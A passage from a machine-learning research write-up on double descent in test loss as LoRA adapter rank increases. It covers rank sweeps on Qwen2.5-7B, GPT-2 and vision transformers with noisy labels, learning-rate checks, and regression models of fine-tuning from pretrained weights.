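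These models were trained on far more or far less data than is now standard for their size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with token budgets proportional to model size, from a quarter to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Repeats again made up 10% of the tokens. Test loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition.

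The worst case for the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. For the largest, with 344 million, it was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. This fits the idea that the harmful pool is one the model can only just memorize, since a larger model can memorize a larger pool. The rise in loss was small, but at its worst setting the largest model did only as well as a model trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the compute. The two-thirds figure relies on a curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the peak.

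Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same effect in linear regression. Suppose the answers depend partly on features the model cannot see, whose true weights have squared length $b^2$. Some training examples appear once and others appear $k$ times. Let $U$ and $D$ be the matrices $X^\top X$ for the visible features of the two groups, counting each repeated example once in $D$. For a given training set, the expected extra test error is

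$$b^2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(U+kD)^{-1}(U+k^2D)(U+kD)^{-1}\right].$$

The damage comes from the $k^2$. The hidden features act like noise, which partly cancels out across $k$ fresh examples but not across $k$ copies of one example, because the noise is identical in every copy.

With $b^2=1$, 100 visible features and 1,000 training rows, the extra error is about 0.11 when every row is different and about 0.15 when ten examples appear ten times each. It is lower, about 0.13, when a single example appears 100 times, because one example can distort only one of the 100 directions.

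Fine-tuning for many passes repeats the entire training set, so it resembles the experiments with 90% repeated tokens more than those with 10%. The comparison is only suggestive because those experiments trained models from scratch, but it means that a peak in fine-tuning could come from the number of passes even if the rank never changed.

### Overfitting without a second descent

If test loss is still rising at the largest rank tested, the curve could be ordinary overfitting or the first half of double descent. Only a fall in test loss at higher ranks would show that it is double descent.

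Training on repeated data can produce a rise in loss with no visible end. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the usual scaling formula. The fitted penalty grew faster than linearly with the number of extra passes over the data, and also with the ratio of model capacity to distinct data. Because this penalty can only increase with more passes, it cannot describe the fall in loss that other researchers saw after several hundred passes. Its good fit applies only to the range of runs used to fit it.

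A rank sweep can also end too early to show what happens after the interpolation threshold, because some models fit their training labels only at very high ranks. GPT-2 needed full rank in Ma's experiment on noisy news articles, so a sweep that stopped at 64 or 128 would have ended well before the threshold.

Test loss can also rise without a model getting worse at its task. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on long written solutions while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on hard mathematics and science questions after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Its loss on held-out solutions kept rising as it memorized the training set.

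Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers before reaching the length limit. It completed 24% of them after one pass and about 89% after 32. More repetition did not always help. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128. Test loss and task accuracy can therefore favour different amounts of training, so double descent in one does not imply double descent in the other.

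### Checks for a rank sweep

A few additional runs or measurements can separate these cases. The last column describes what an experimenter should find if capacity is the cause.

| Observation | Check | Result if capacity causes a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss jumps during a run | Lower the learning rate until the jump disappears | Final test loss still peaks at an intermediate rank |
| High ranks do worse at a shared learning rate | Choose a rate for each rank | The peak remains, and larger adapters fit the training labels at least as well |
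| Test loss peaks during one run | Train every rank for several different lengths | Final test loss peaks across ranks, usually at a lower rank after longer training |
| Test loss rises when examples repeat | Fix the number of passes, vary the rank and track training loss | The peak lies near the rank where training loss approaches zero |
| Test loss is still rising at the last rank | Measure training accuracy and continue to full rank | Test loss falls at ranks beyond the interpolation threshold |

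How the experimenter chooses each learning rate affects the second check. Choosing the rate with the lowest test loss can select one too low to fit the wrong labels, which acts like early stopping and may remove a real peak. Choosing the rate with the lowest training loss avoids that problem and tests whether the peak remains when every adapter trains well. Choosing by test loss is still more useful to someone who only wants the best model, so a careful experimenter would report both results.

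Training on corrected labels can also help distinguish a jump caused by an excessive learning rate, which should remain, from a peak caused by memorizing wrong labels, which should shrink or disappear. It cannot distinguish a peak over training time from a peak over rank, because label noise strengthens both. A peak that remains on clean labels does not necessarily come from the learning rate, since ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels also had one.

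## Test loss as adapter rank grows

Ma measured how final test loss changes with adapter rank in two language models and four vision transformers, then checked whether something other than capacity could explain the results.

### How the rank sweeps worked

Each model learned a classification task from 5,000 labelled examples. In the main sweeps, Ma replaced 20% of the training labels with a randomly chosen wrong class and left the test labels correct. The adapters modified the query, key and value matrices in the model's last six blocks. Every run also trained a new output layer, so rank 0 means training only the output layer.

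For every model except GPT-2, Ma compared the adapters with dense fine-tuning of the same matrices. Runs with the same seed used the same examples and wrong labels, which matters because an unlucky set of labels raises test loss at every rank. With Qwen2.5-7B at rank 1,792, test loss had a standard deviation of 0.023 nats across seeds, but the difference from dense fine-tuning with the same seed ranged only from about 0.013 to 0.019 nats.

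Within each model's main sweep, all ranks and the dense runs shared one learning rate. The factor multiplying $BA$ was 1 at every rank, so the best learning rate should fall as rank grows.

### Qwen2.5-7B on noisy news articles

The Qwen runs made 20 passes over 5,000 AG News articles, with three seeds at each rank. The table lists most of the ranks tested. The last column is the adapter's test loss minus that of dense fine-tuning.

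| Rank | Adapter weights relative to dense | Test loss | Test accuracy | Gap to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.494 | 85.4% | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.483 | 85.8% | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.080 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.538 | 83.0% | 0.116 |
| 448 | 42% | 0.480 | 86.0% | 0.058 |
| 900 | 84% | 0.463 | 86.7% | 0.041 |
| 1,075 (parity) | 100% | 0.457 | 87.0% | 0.035 |
| 1,792 | 167% | 0.438 | 87.8% | 0.016 |
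| 3,584 (full rank) | 333% | 0.455 | 87.7% | 0.033 |
| Dense fine-tuning | 100% | 0.422 | 87.2% | 0 |

Test loss followed a double descent curve as rank grew. It reached its pre-peak minimum at rank 1, rose to a peak at rank 64 and then fell below the earlier minimum. The peak was higher than the rank-1 loss in every seed. It was near the interpolation threshold, which lay somewhere between ranks 8 and 64. No ranks were tested between 8 and 64 or between 64 and 448, so the true peak could be some distance from rank 64 and higher than 0.538.

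Raising the rank from 1 to 64 had a modest effect, lowering the geometric mean probability of the right answer by about 5% and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The second descent also improved only slightly on rank 1. At rank 448, where the adapter still saved weights, test loss was 0.003 nats lower than at rank 1, too small a difference to be conclusive with three seeds. By rank 900 the improvement was consistent across seeds, but it was only 0.020 nats and required 900 times as many adapter weights.

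Dense fine-tuning had the lowest test loss, below that of every adapter in every seed, even though it fitted every wrong label. Training only the output layer left most of the wrong labels unfitted but gave a higher test loss. The harm from memorizing wrong labels therefore did not outweigh the benefit of adjusting the attention matrices, at least for dense fine-tuning. At rank 512, the key and value adapters had already reached full rank, but the model's test loss was still 0.053 nats higher than with dense fine-tuning.

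Comparing the models by accuracy gives a different order than comparing them by loss. The adapters at ranks 1,400, 1,792 and 3,584 were slightly more accurate than dense fine-tuning, by at most 0.5 percentage points. That lead is tentative with only three seeds, but the largest adapters showed no sign of making more mistakes. Their higher loss must come from the probabilities they assigned.

The rise from 0.438 nats at rank 1,792 to 0.455 at full rank also appeared in every seed. It could be a final ascent, but Ma did not tune the learning rate separately for full rank. By the rule Chen and colleagues derived for this kind of adapter, doubling the rank should lower the best learning rate by a factor of about 1.4, so if the shared rate was right for rank 1,792, it was about 1.4 times too high for full rank. Raising the rate by that factor at rank 1,792 increased test loss by 0.059 nats, more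 than three times the rise at full rank. An unsuitable learning rate is therefore enough to explain the rise, and a few full-rank runs at a lower rate would test this.

### GPT-2 on the same task

GPT-2 gave a very different curve on noisy AG News articles. Test loss fell from 0.492 nats with the output layer alone to 0.459 at rank 8, then climbed to 0.469 at rank 64, 0.632 at rank 256 and 0.750 at full rank (768). Accuracy fell from 89.4% at rank 8 to 80.5% at full rank.

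A small adapter worked best here. Steele tested six ranks from 2 to 64 on DistilBERT, another small language model, using AG News with 30% of the labels wrong, and also found that a small rank, about 8, worked best.

GPT-2's curve does not rule out a second descent, because full rank (768) was the last rank tested and the only one to pass 99% training accuracy. Test loss rose by 0.041 nats between ranks 384 and 512 but by only 0.018 between 512 and 768, which could mean that a peak was near. Training a few adapters with ranks above 768 would show whether the loss starts to fall.

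The difference between the two language models is hard to attribute to their size. GPT-2 trained for 12 passes instead of 20, at a learning rate more than seven times as high, and reached its interpolation threshold at a far higher rank.

### Four vision transformers

Ma trained the vision models for 40 passes over CIFAR-100. They took less compute to run, so Ma could use more seeds and raise the adapter rank past full rank in three of the models. The table gives test losses, with ranks in brackets.

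| Model | Pre-peak minimum | Peak | Full rank | Largest rank | Dense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 1.571 (1) | 2.102 (64) | 2.069 (192) | 1.953 (768) | 1.979 |
| ViT-Tiny | 1.537 (1) | 1.902 (96) | 1.871 (192) | 1.836 (768) | 1.802 |
| DeiT-Small | 1.396 (1) | 1.529 (24) | 1.397 (384) | 1.363 (768) | 1.322 |
| Swin-Tiny | 1.353 (1) | none | 1.602 (768) | 1.602 (768) | 1.530 |

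DeiT-Tiny's test loss rose 0.531 nats from its minimum to its peak, nearly ten times Qwen's rise. This lowered the geometric mean probability of the right answer by 41%. At full rank, which is 192, test loss had fallen only 0.033 nats from the peak, so a sweep that stopped there would have appeared to show a plateau. Beyond full rank, test loss kept falling, to 2.019 nats at rank 384, 1.983 at 576 and 1.953 at 768. These larger adapters cannot express anything that the rank-192 adapter cannot, so the improvement must come from which of the same corrections training produces.

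At every rank from 8 upward, including 768, DeiT-Tiny's test loss was higher than the 1.709 nats it reached with no adapter, when only the output layer was trained. Accuracy recovered more than loss did, rising from 53.9% at rank 64 to 57.5% at rank 768. This was slightly above the 57.1% from training the output layer alone but well below the 60.4% at rank 1.

ViT-Tiny, which has the same width as DeiT-Tiny but a different training history, had a similar curve. DeiT-Small is twice as wide and behaved more like Qwen. Its peak was low, its loss returned to the rank-1 level by full rank, and at twice full rank its loss was lower in every seed.

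Swin-Tiny's test loss rose from rank 1 to full rank without a peak, although the rank-1 adapter had already fitted 99.2% of the training labels. If rank 1 is at or past the interpolation threshold, the usual account of double descent predicts that loss should instead fall as rank grows. Accuracy, however, rose from 65.8% at rank 1 to 68.3% at rank 96, then fell to 66.2% at full rank. The learning rate probably explains part of the increase in loss, since the shared rate was ten times the best rate for dense fine-tuning of this model. When each adapter had its own rate, test loss at rank 384 was only 0.016 nats higher than at rank 1, compared with 0.159 nats at the shared rate. But neither adapter fitted all its training labels at its own rate, so this comparison doesn't show what happens after interpolation.

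### Two reference points, two verdicts

How good a second descent is depends on what it is compared with. Ma uses two measures. If $L(r)$ is the test loss at rank $r$, they are

$$\text{recovery}(r) = \frac{L_{\text{peak}} - L(r)}{L_{\text{peak}} - L_{\text{min}}}, \qquad \text{gap}(r) = L(r) - L_{\text{dense}},$$

where $L_{\text{min}}$ is the pre-peak minimum. Recovery is 0 at the peak, 1 when the loss has returned to its earlier minimum and more than 1 when it has gone lower. The gap is positive as long as dense fine-tuning has the lower loss.

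A study of networks trained from scratch can usually measure only recovery, because there is no unrestricted version of the network to compare with. An adapter has one, and the two measures can disagree. Setting the gap to zero gives the recovery at which an adapter matches dense fine-tuning:

$$\frac{L_{\text{peak}} - L_{\text{dense}}}{L_{\text{peak}} - L_{\text{min}}}.$$

This number is above 1 when dense fine-tuning beats the best small adapter and below 1 when it does not.

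| Model | Recovery at full rank | Highest recovery | Recovery needed to match dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.10 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

In the second descent, Qwen's test loss fell well below its earlier minimum but never got as low as with dense fine-tuning. DeiT-Tiny showed the opposite pattern: its second descent reversed only slightly more than a quarter of the rise, but at rank 768 its loss was 0.024 nats lower than with dense fine-tuning, which had itself done badly.

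The two measures suit different decisions. Someone who has settled on LoRA and only needs to choose a rank should compare a large adapter with the best small one. Someone who could also use dense fine-tuning should consider the adapter's gap to it and the number of weights. At the shared learning rate, no adapter between the peak and parity matched dense fine-tuning on any of the four models in the table. DeiT-Tiny first passed Ma's statistical equivalence test, with a margin of 0.05 nats, at rank 576, where the adapter had four times as many weights as the matrices it corrected.

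Rank-1 adapters often had lower test loss than dense fine-tuning. At the shared learning rate, rank 1's loss was 0.400 nats lower on DeiT-Tiny and 0.272 nats lower on ViT-Tiny, with less than 1% of the weights. It was also 0.071 nats lower on Swin-Tiny when each method had its own learning rate. On Qwen, it was 0.061 nats higher.

On Qwen, the rank-1 adapter memorized almost none of the wrong labels but still had a higher test loss than full fine-tuning, so avoiding memorization did not ensure a lower test loss. This complicates the common view that adapters cope better with wrong labels than full fine-tuning does. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim, Kim and Lee that found adapters generally more robust when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong, and attributed this to their limited capacity to memorize. The small adapters on DeiT-Tiny, ViT-Tiny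 and Swin-Tiny fit that explanation.

### How much depends on the learning rate

Ma also searched for the best learning rate at several individual ranks, using three seeds. For DeiT-Tiny, the test losses were:

| Rank | Shared rate | Own best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2.105 | 1.968 |
| 128 | 2.089 | 1.945 |
| 192 | 2.069 | 1.987 |
| 576 | 1.983 | 1.979 |
| 768 | 1.953 | 1.953 |
| Dense fine-tuning | 1.979 | 1.948 |

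With a learning rate tuned for it, the rank-128 adapter seemed to match dense fine-tuning while training fewer weights. But that rate was the best of several tried on three seeds, so the choice partly reflected luck, and it was close to the point where training became unstable. Ma therefore repeated the comparison on ten new seeds, keeping the chosen rates. The adapter's test loss was now 0.062 nats higher than that of dense fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.099), and it was higher on nine of the ten seeds. The apparent equivalence at rank 576 also weakened, because a higher learning rate improved dense fine-tuning but not the adapter, leaving the adapter's loss 0.031 nats higher.

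In the same runs, the second descent was much smaller when each rank had its own rate. DeiT-Tiny's test loss fell by 0.152 nats between ranks 96 and 768 at the shared rate, but by only 0.015 at separate rates. The adapters trained at separate rates all fitted 100% of their training labels, so the smaller ones did not improve by leaving wrong labels unfitted. DeiT-Small's test loss fell by 0.087 nats between ranks 192 and 768 at the shared rate and by 0.015 at separate rates.

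Much of the second descent in these two models may therefore reflect a learning rate that was too low for the middle ranks, but some of it could be real. Rank 128 had a loss of 2.009 nats on the ten new seeds, which is worse than on the three seeds used to choose its learning rate and 0.056 nats above the result for rank 768. Settling the question would require running every rank on the same set of fresh seeds. The evidence that loss rises from rank 1 is much stronger, because the lowest loss at any higher rank in the table is 0.37 nats above the rank-1 loss.

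The evidence for Qwen is incomplete. Dense fine-tuning and the adapters at ranks 1,075 and 1,792 all did best at the shared learning rate, which supports the gaps of 0.035 and 0.016 nats. At rank 448, Ma tried only one other rate, nearly three times as high, and test loss rose from 0.480 to 0.657. Ma did not search at rank 64, where test loss peaked. The rule from Chen and colleagues suggests that the best rate there is about five times the best rate at rank 1,792. But every increase Ma tried on a Qwen adapter made it worse, so a higher rate might not lower the peak as it lowered DeiT-Tiny's losses at the middle ranks.

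### Overconfidence or real mistakes

Temperature scaling helps separate a rise in mistakes from a rise in overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing which class ranks first.

Ma chose the temperature on 5,000 correctly labelled images held out from both the training and test sets. The best value for DeiT-Tiny was 1.35 at rank 64, where its predictions had been overconfident, and 0.85 at rank 1, where they had been underconfident. Applying these temperatures reduced the rise in test loss from 0.53 to 0.44 nats. Most of the rise remained, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy from 60.4% to 53.9%.

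The temperature-scaling check covers only DeiT-Tiny. It would also be informative on Qwen, where the largest adapters were at least as accurate as dense fine-tuning but had a higher loss. If temperature scaling closed the gap in loss, users could adjust one number after training instead of using dense fine-tuning.

### Wrong labels, clean labels and human errors

If memorizing wrong labels causes the peak, more wrong labels should make it higher. Ma repeated the DeiT-Tiny sweep with 10%, 40% and 60% of the labels wrong. Test loss was lowest at rank 1 each time, and its rise from that minimum grew with the share of wrong labels.

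Label errors are seldom random in practice, because people tend to confuse similar classes. Ma therefore also used CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong. These realistic errors produced a large peak in test loss but almost no second descent. Loss rose from 1.743 nats at rank 1 to 2.408 at rank 64, then fell only to 2.350 at twice full rank, reversing about 9% of the rise.

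With correct labels, DeiT-Tiny's test loss still rose without a peak, from 1.186 nats at rank 1 to 1.519 at full rank, where the sweep ended. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 66.4% to 65.7%. Temperature scaling removed about half of the rise in loss, so the larger adapters had made the model's probabilities less reliable.

A higher rank can also help when labels are clean. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best validation accuracy during training rose from 62.0% at rank 4 to 67.0% at rank 256. On CIFAR-100, it rose only from 73.9% to 74.3%.

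These results are compatible with a peak in test loss at higher capacity. On MNLI, the penalized training loss was still about 0.79 nats at rank 256, so the model was far from fitting its training set. Extra capacity should help below the interpolation threshold. Zhang and colleagues also used the best point of each run, which hides any damage from later training.

Awofeso and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with adapters from rank 1 to full rank, tuning the learning rate for each configuration. Validation accuracy was good while the stable rank of the adapted weights stayed close to that of the pretrained weights, but it fell once the stable rank drifted past a certain point, which depended on the task and the model. Longer training increased the drift. This supports the idea that large adapters can do harm even with well-chosen learning rates. It is weak evidence about a second descent, because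 the paper describes the decline in terms of stable rank, not as a curve of test loss against the chosen adapter rank.

### Longer training and more data

After 20 passes over the training data, DeiT-Tiny's test loss rose with rank across the whole range tested. With longer training, a peak appeared and then moved to a lower rank.

More passes also raised the loss of the large adapters without removing the advantage of the largest:

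| Passes | Rank 64 | Rank 192 | Rank 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.102 | 2.069 | 2.019 |
| 80 | 2.351 | 2.269 | 2.192 |
| 160 | 2.676 | 2.538 | 2.460 |

Test loss also rose with dense fine-tuning, from 1.971 nats after 40 passes to 2.140 after 80. Training for longer therefore does not complete the second descent here. All these runs used the same learning rate, so the advantage of rank 384 may again be partly due to tuning.

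The conventional scaling factor of $\alpha/r$ can hide the peak. With that factor, the curve was nearly flat after 40 passes because the large adapters had barely begun to fit all their labels. After 80 or 160 passes, these adapters had fit their labels, and their test losses ended at least 0.62 nats above the rank-1 minimum. A flat curve of test loss against rank can therefore simply be a result of too little training.

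Doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 images lowered the rank-1 loss from 1.571 to 1.433 nats but raised the rank-64 loss from 2.102 to 2.168. The rise at rank 64 resembles the cases in which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that more data made a model worse. It is weaker evidence, because the results for the larger set come from two seeds. Training also made 40 passes over each set, so the larger set had twice as many training steps, and longer training raises the loss on its own.

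### Other ways of adding capacity

A bottleneck adapter, a small network placed inside each block, also restricts fine-tuning. It compresses the block's numbers into a shorter list and then expands them again. The length of the shorter list plays the role of rank. On DeiT-Tiny, test loss rose from 1.611 nats at length 1 to 2.339 at length 256, then fell only to 2.323 at 512. The rise is therefore not specific to LoRA, and this second descent was even weaker.

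Dense fine-tuning has a peak of its own when capacity is the number of blocks it trains. Ma started with the output layer alone and then trained the last one to six blocks of DeiT-Tiny:

| Blocks trained | All weights in those blocks | Attention matrices only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.709 | 1.709 |
| 1 | 2.288 | 2.300 |
| 2 | 2.206 | 2.366 |
| 6 | 1.814 | 1.971 |

The recoveries were 0.82 and 0.60, much higher than the 0.06 that LoRA reached at full rank, although neither curve returned to its starting point. The comparison is not exact, because adding a block changes which parts of the model can be trained, while adding rank only affects how freely the same parts can change.

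These curves also affect the gap between LoRA and dense fine-tuning. The usual reference for DeiT-Tiny, 1.971 nats on these five seeds, was measured past the peak in dense fine-tuning's test loss. If the adapters and the dense runs had covered only the last two blocks, the reference would have been 0.395 nats higher, and the adapters might have compared very differently. Any claim about whether LoRA matches dense fine-tuning therefore applies to a particular choice of blocks.

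The climb in test loss persisted under several other changes to the DeiT-Tiny experiment, including different strengths of weight decay, adapters on the feed-forward layers and the use of CIFAR-10. Random crops, flips and blended images made it smaller. Choosing the training settings and stopping point separately for each rank reduced it from 0.53 to 0.16 nats, but only with models that had not yet fitted all their labels.

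### How far the results extend

All these experiments use classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few fixed answers. The evidence for double descent in a fine-tuned language model comes mainly from Qwen, using one dataset of four news topics, artificial label noise and three seeds. In GPT-2, test loss climbs without a visible descent. The dense reference trained only attention matrices in six blocks, so the Qwen results do not show how an adapter compares with fine-tuning the whole model.

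None of Ma's models generated text, which is the more common use of fine-tuned language models. Results from Thinking Machines suggest a different pattern for models that do. The company fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on written instructions and reasoning, at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, though those with higher rank kept up for more steps. Each run went through its data once, so the models had little chance to memorize individual examples, and extra capacity went into learning more of the task.

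Adapter placement also matters. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even when the two had about the same number of weights. Ma's Qwen adapters were all on attention matrices, so the peak and the best adapter might both occur at other ranks if the adapters were on the feed-forward layers.

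## Why fine-tuning changes the curve

The rank sweeps differed from the textbook curve in two ways. First, in DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, test loss never returned to its rank-1 level, however large the adapter. This may be because pretrained weights give fine-tuning a far better start than training from scratch. Second, full-rank adapters ended with a different test loss from dense fine-tuning, although both could express the same corrections. Capacity therefore cannot explain this difference, which must come from how the optimizer searches.

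### Starting from pretrained weights

Ma isolates the effect of the starting weights in a version of least-squares regression. The model has $p$ independent features of variance 1 and is trained on $n$ examples with noise variance $s^2$. Training begins at pretrained weights $w_0$ instead of zero. If the true weights are $w^*$, the starting error $D = \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2$ is the excess test error before any fine-tuning. Training can move the weights only along $k$ randomly chosen directions, so $k$ stands in for the adapter's rank.

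On average, a share $1-k/p$ of the starting error lies in directions that training cannot reach. This part adds to the test error directly. It also acts as extra noise during training, just as missing features did in ordinary regression. Below the interpolation threshold,

$$\text{excess error} = v + (s^2+v)\,\frac{k}{n-k-1}, \qquad v = D\left(1-\frac{k}{p}\right).$$

At full capacity, where $k=p$ and nothing is out of reach,

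$$\text{excess error} = D\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + s^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}.$$

The second formula is the same as for minimum-norm regression from zero, with $D$ in place of the signal. Gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point, so only the distance from that point matters. When $k$ is between the threshold and full capacity, the last term becomes $(s^2+v)\,n/(k-n-1)$ by the same reasoning.

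With 2,000 features, 200 examples and noise variance 1, the formulas give:

| Trainable directions | 0 | 20 | 100 | 180 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, $D=0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.49 | 11.9 | 5.20 | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Poor start, $D=4$ | 4.00 | 4.51 | 8.65 | 47.6 | 22.0 | 7.82 | 4.35 | 3.71 |

Both rows have a peak and a second descent. With the good start, even the largest model ends above the initial error of 0.25, so fine-tuning raised the error at every capacity. With the poor start, fine-tuning at full capacity lowers the error from 4 to 3.71. This benefit appears only when training can move the weights in more than about 1,350 of the 2,000 directions.

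The crossover between the two cases follows from comparing what training gains with what it costs. At full capacity, training removes a share $n/p$ of the starting error, which is a gain of $Dn/p$. Fitting the noise costs $s^2n/(p-n-1)$. The gain is larger when

$$D > s^2\,\frac{p}{p-n-1},$$

or about 1.11 here. When features far outnumber examples, the crossover is close to the noise variance itself. Fitting every label then helps only if the pretrained model's error is larger than the noise in the new labels. More examples don't necessarily make this easier. With 1,000 examples the crossover rises to about 2.0, because the full model is then closer to its own threshold and fits the noise less harmlessly.

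### How well the regression model matches the adapters

The regression model explains why a large adapter in the rank sweeps can fit its data exactly and still do worse than a tiny one, which mostly keeps the pretrained solution. It also predicts that more label noise raises the high-rank end of the curve relative to the low-rank end, as it did in the DeiT-Tiny sweep.

Comparing dense fine-tuning that fits every label with training only the output layer shows roughly which side of the crossover a real network is on. Dense fine-tuning gave a test loss about 0.25 nats higher than output-layer training on DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, but 0.07 nats lower on Qwen2.5-7B. In terms of the regression model, the two small vision transformers started close enough to the right answer for fitting noisy labels to hurt, while Qwen did not.

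That explanation describes the results rather than predicting them, because nobody measured the starting error separately. It is also slightly odd, because Qwen is by far the largest of these models and one might expect it to have the best start. Qwen's features may instead make noise less harmful, as in benign overfitting, which needs the unequal variances that the regression model leaves out. No experiment has compared these two explanations on Qwen.

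The shape of the curve fits the regression model less well. In that model, the error at the threshold is infinite, and almost all of the rise disappears by full capacity. DeiT-Tiny's error had a broad, modest peak, and only 6% of the rise had disappeared by full rank. Stopping training after a fixed number of passes could flatten a sharp peak, but it would not obviously leave such a long plateau.

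The regression model also has no first descent. Its error rises as soon as $k$ exceeds zero, whereas every network Ma tested at both rank 0 and rank 1 had a lower test loss at rank 1. This is probably because the regression model draws its directions at random, while LoRA trains $A$ as well as $B$ and so can learn a useful direction. If the single trainable direction pointed from $w_0$ to $w^*$, training could remove the entire starting error, leaving an excess error of about 0.005 from noise. A rank-1 adapter probably falls between a random direction and this ideal one.

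### Corrupting the pretrained weights

If the pretrained weights shape the curve, damaging them should change it. Ma tested this on DeiT-Tiny by mixing random numbers into the pretrained weights of the six adapted blocks, then training adapters of ranks 4, 24, 64 and 192 on the usual noisy images. In the table, the rise is the difference between the highest and lowest test loss on this grid, and recovery is the share of that rise the second descent had reversed by full rank.

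| Share of pretrained weights kept | Rise in test loss | Training accuracy at rank 4 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 | 81.5% | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 75.5% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 69% | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0.76 | 57% | 0.23 |

The rise grew as the starting weights got worse, as the regression model predicts. In that model, the unreachable part of the starting error acts as noise and raises the peak. The model also predicts that the second descent should end below the earlier minimum if the starting weights are bad enough, but this did not happen at any level of corruption, even when the adapted blocks kept none of their pretrained weights.

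Recovery increased with heavy corruption, but Ma warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. With half or more of the weights replaced, the rank-4 adapter was underfitting a damaged network, so its loss was no longer a proper pre-peak minimum. Recovery barely changed between 100% and 75%, which is the cleanest comparison.

The experiment also changes more than distance. In the regression model, a worse start leaves the features intact, but replacing weights in a network's blocks with random numbers damages the features that later layers receive, and an adapter on the attention matrices may be unable to repair damage elsewhere in the block. The sweep stopped at full rank, although DeiT-Tiny's loss kept falling beyond that point when the weights were intact. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good start lowers the peak, but it doesn't show whether a poor start allows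 a complete second descent.

Training from scratch gives mixed evidence on that second claim. ResNets trained on the same noisy images ended below their earlier minimum, but the vision transformer did not. Both started from random weights, so initialization cannot be the only influence.

### Training only a linear head

Theories of fine-tuning often simplify the problem by freezing the pretrained network and training only a linear output layer, or head. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Complexity in Large Language Models*, Luo, Wang and Huang (2024) proved that this setup produces double descent as the pretrained model gets larger. They measure capacity by $p$, the number of values the frozen model passes to the head for each input.

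In their setting, each token is a noisy linear function of the one before it, the frozen model turns tokens into features linearly, and the head predicts the next token by least squares. When $p$ is below the number of examples $n$, the error approaches

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\epsilon)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\epsilon)$ is the total noise variance over the outputs. This is the familiar noise term from ordinary regression, extended to several outputs. It rises from zero and explodes at $p=n$. Past the threshold, the error falls again. Luo and colleagues conclude that the first descent is degenerate, with its minimum at a model size of zero.

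That minimum is largely a result of how the error is defined. The error compares the trained head with the best possible head on the same features, so it leaves out whatever those features cannot predict. A model with no features has zero error by this measure, although it predicts nothing. A larger pretrained model usually has better features, and the total test loss would include that benefit.

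The model in the accompanying experiment is less like a language model than its description suggests. Luo and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with hidden sizes from 50 to 350. They did not pretrain it, but froze its weights at random values. They then trained the head on 100 to 250 examples and tested it on 20. They also changed the process that generated the data as the transformer grew, so the task changed too. Test loss rose and then fell, as earlier work on random features would predict.

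The formula also does not describe a head trained on a real model for a limited time. With Qwen2.5-7B, the head takes 3,584 features, so with 5,000 examples $\gamma$ is 0.72. A converged least-squares head would be close to the peak, with an excess error of about 2.5 times the noise variance. Yet the head that Ma trained reached only 80.3% training accuracy, about the share of correct labels, so it showed little sign of fitting the noise. The comparison is not exact because the losses differ, but the most likely reason is that training ended long before the head converged.

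Luo and colleagues recommend that the amount of training data be much larger than the model's size. They base this advice on the part of the curve below the threshold. It does not apply to adapters, because their theory describes what happens when the size of the frozen model changes and the fine-tuning method stays the same, whereas someone choosing an adapter's rank keeps the model fixed and changes how it is fine-tuned.

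### Frozen weights as a source of noise

A model with some weights frozen and others trained is closer to an adapter. In *Double Double Descent*, Dar and Baraniuk (2020) analysed transfer between two regression tasks. They solved a source task, copied some of the resulting weights into a model for the target task, and froze them. They then trained $k$ other weights on $n$ target examples and set the rest to zero.

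Let $e$ be the squared error in the copied weights, $z$ the squared length of the true weights that the model sets to zero, and $f$ the squared length of the true weights in the free positions. The total test error, including the unavoidable noise, is

$$\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}\,(s^2+z+e) \qquad (k \le n-2),$$

$$\frac{k-1}{k-n-1}\,(s^2+z+e) + \left(1-\frac{n}{k}\right)f \qquad (k \ge n+2).$$

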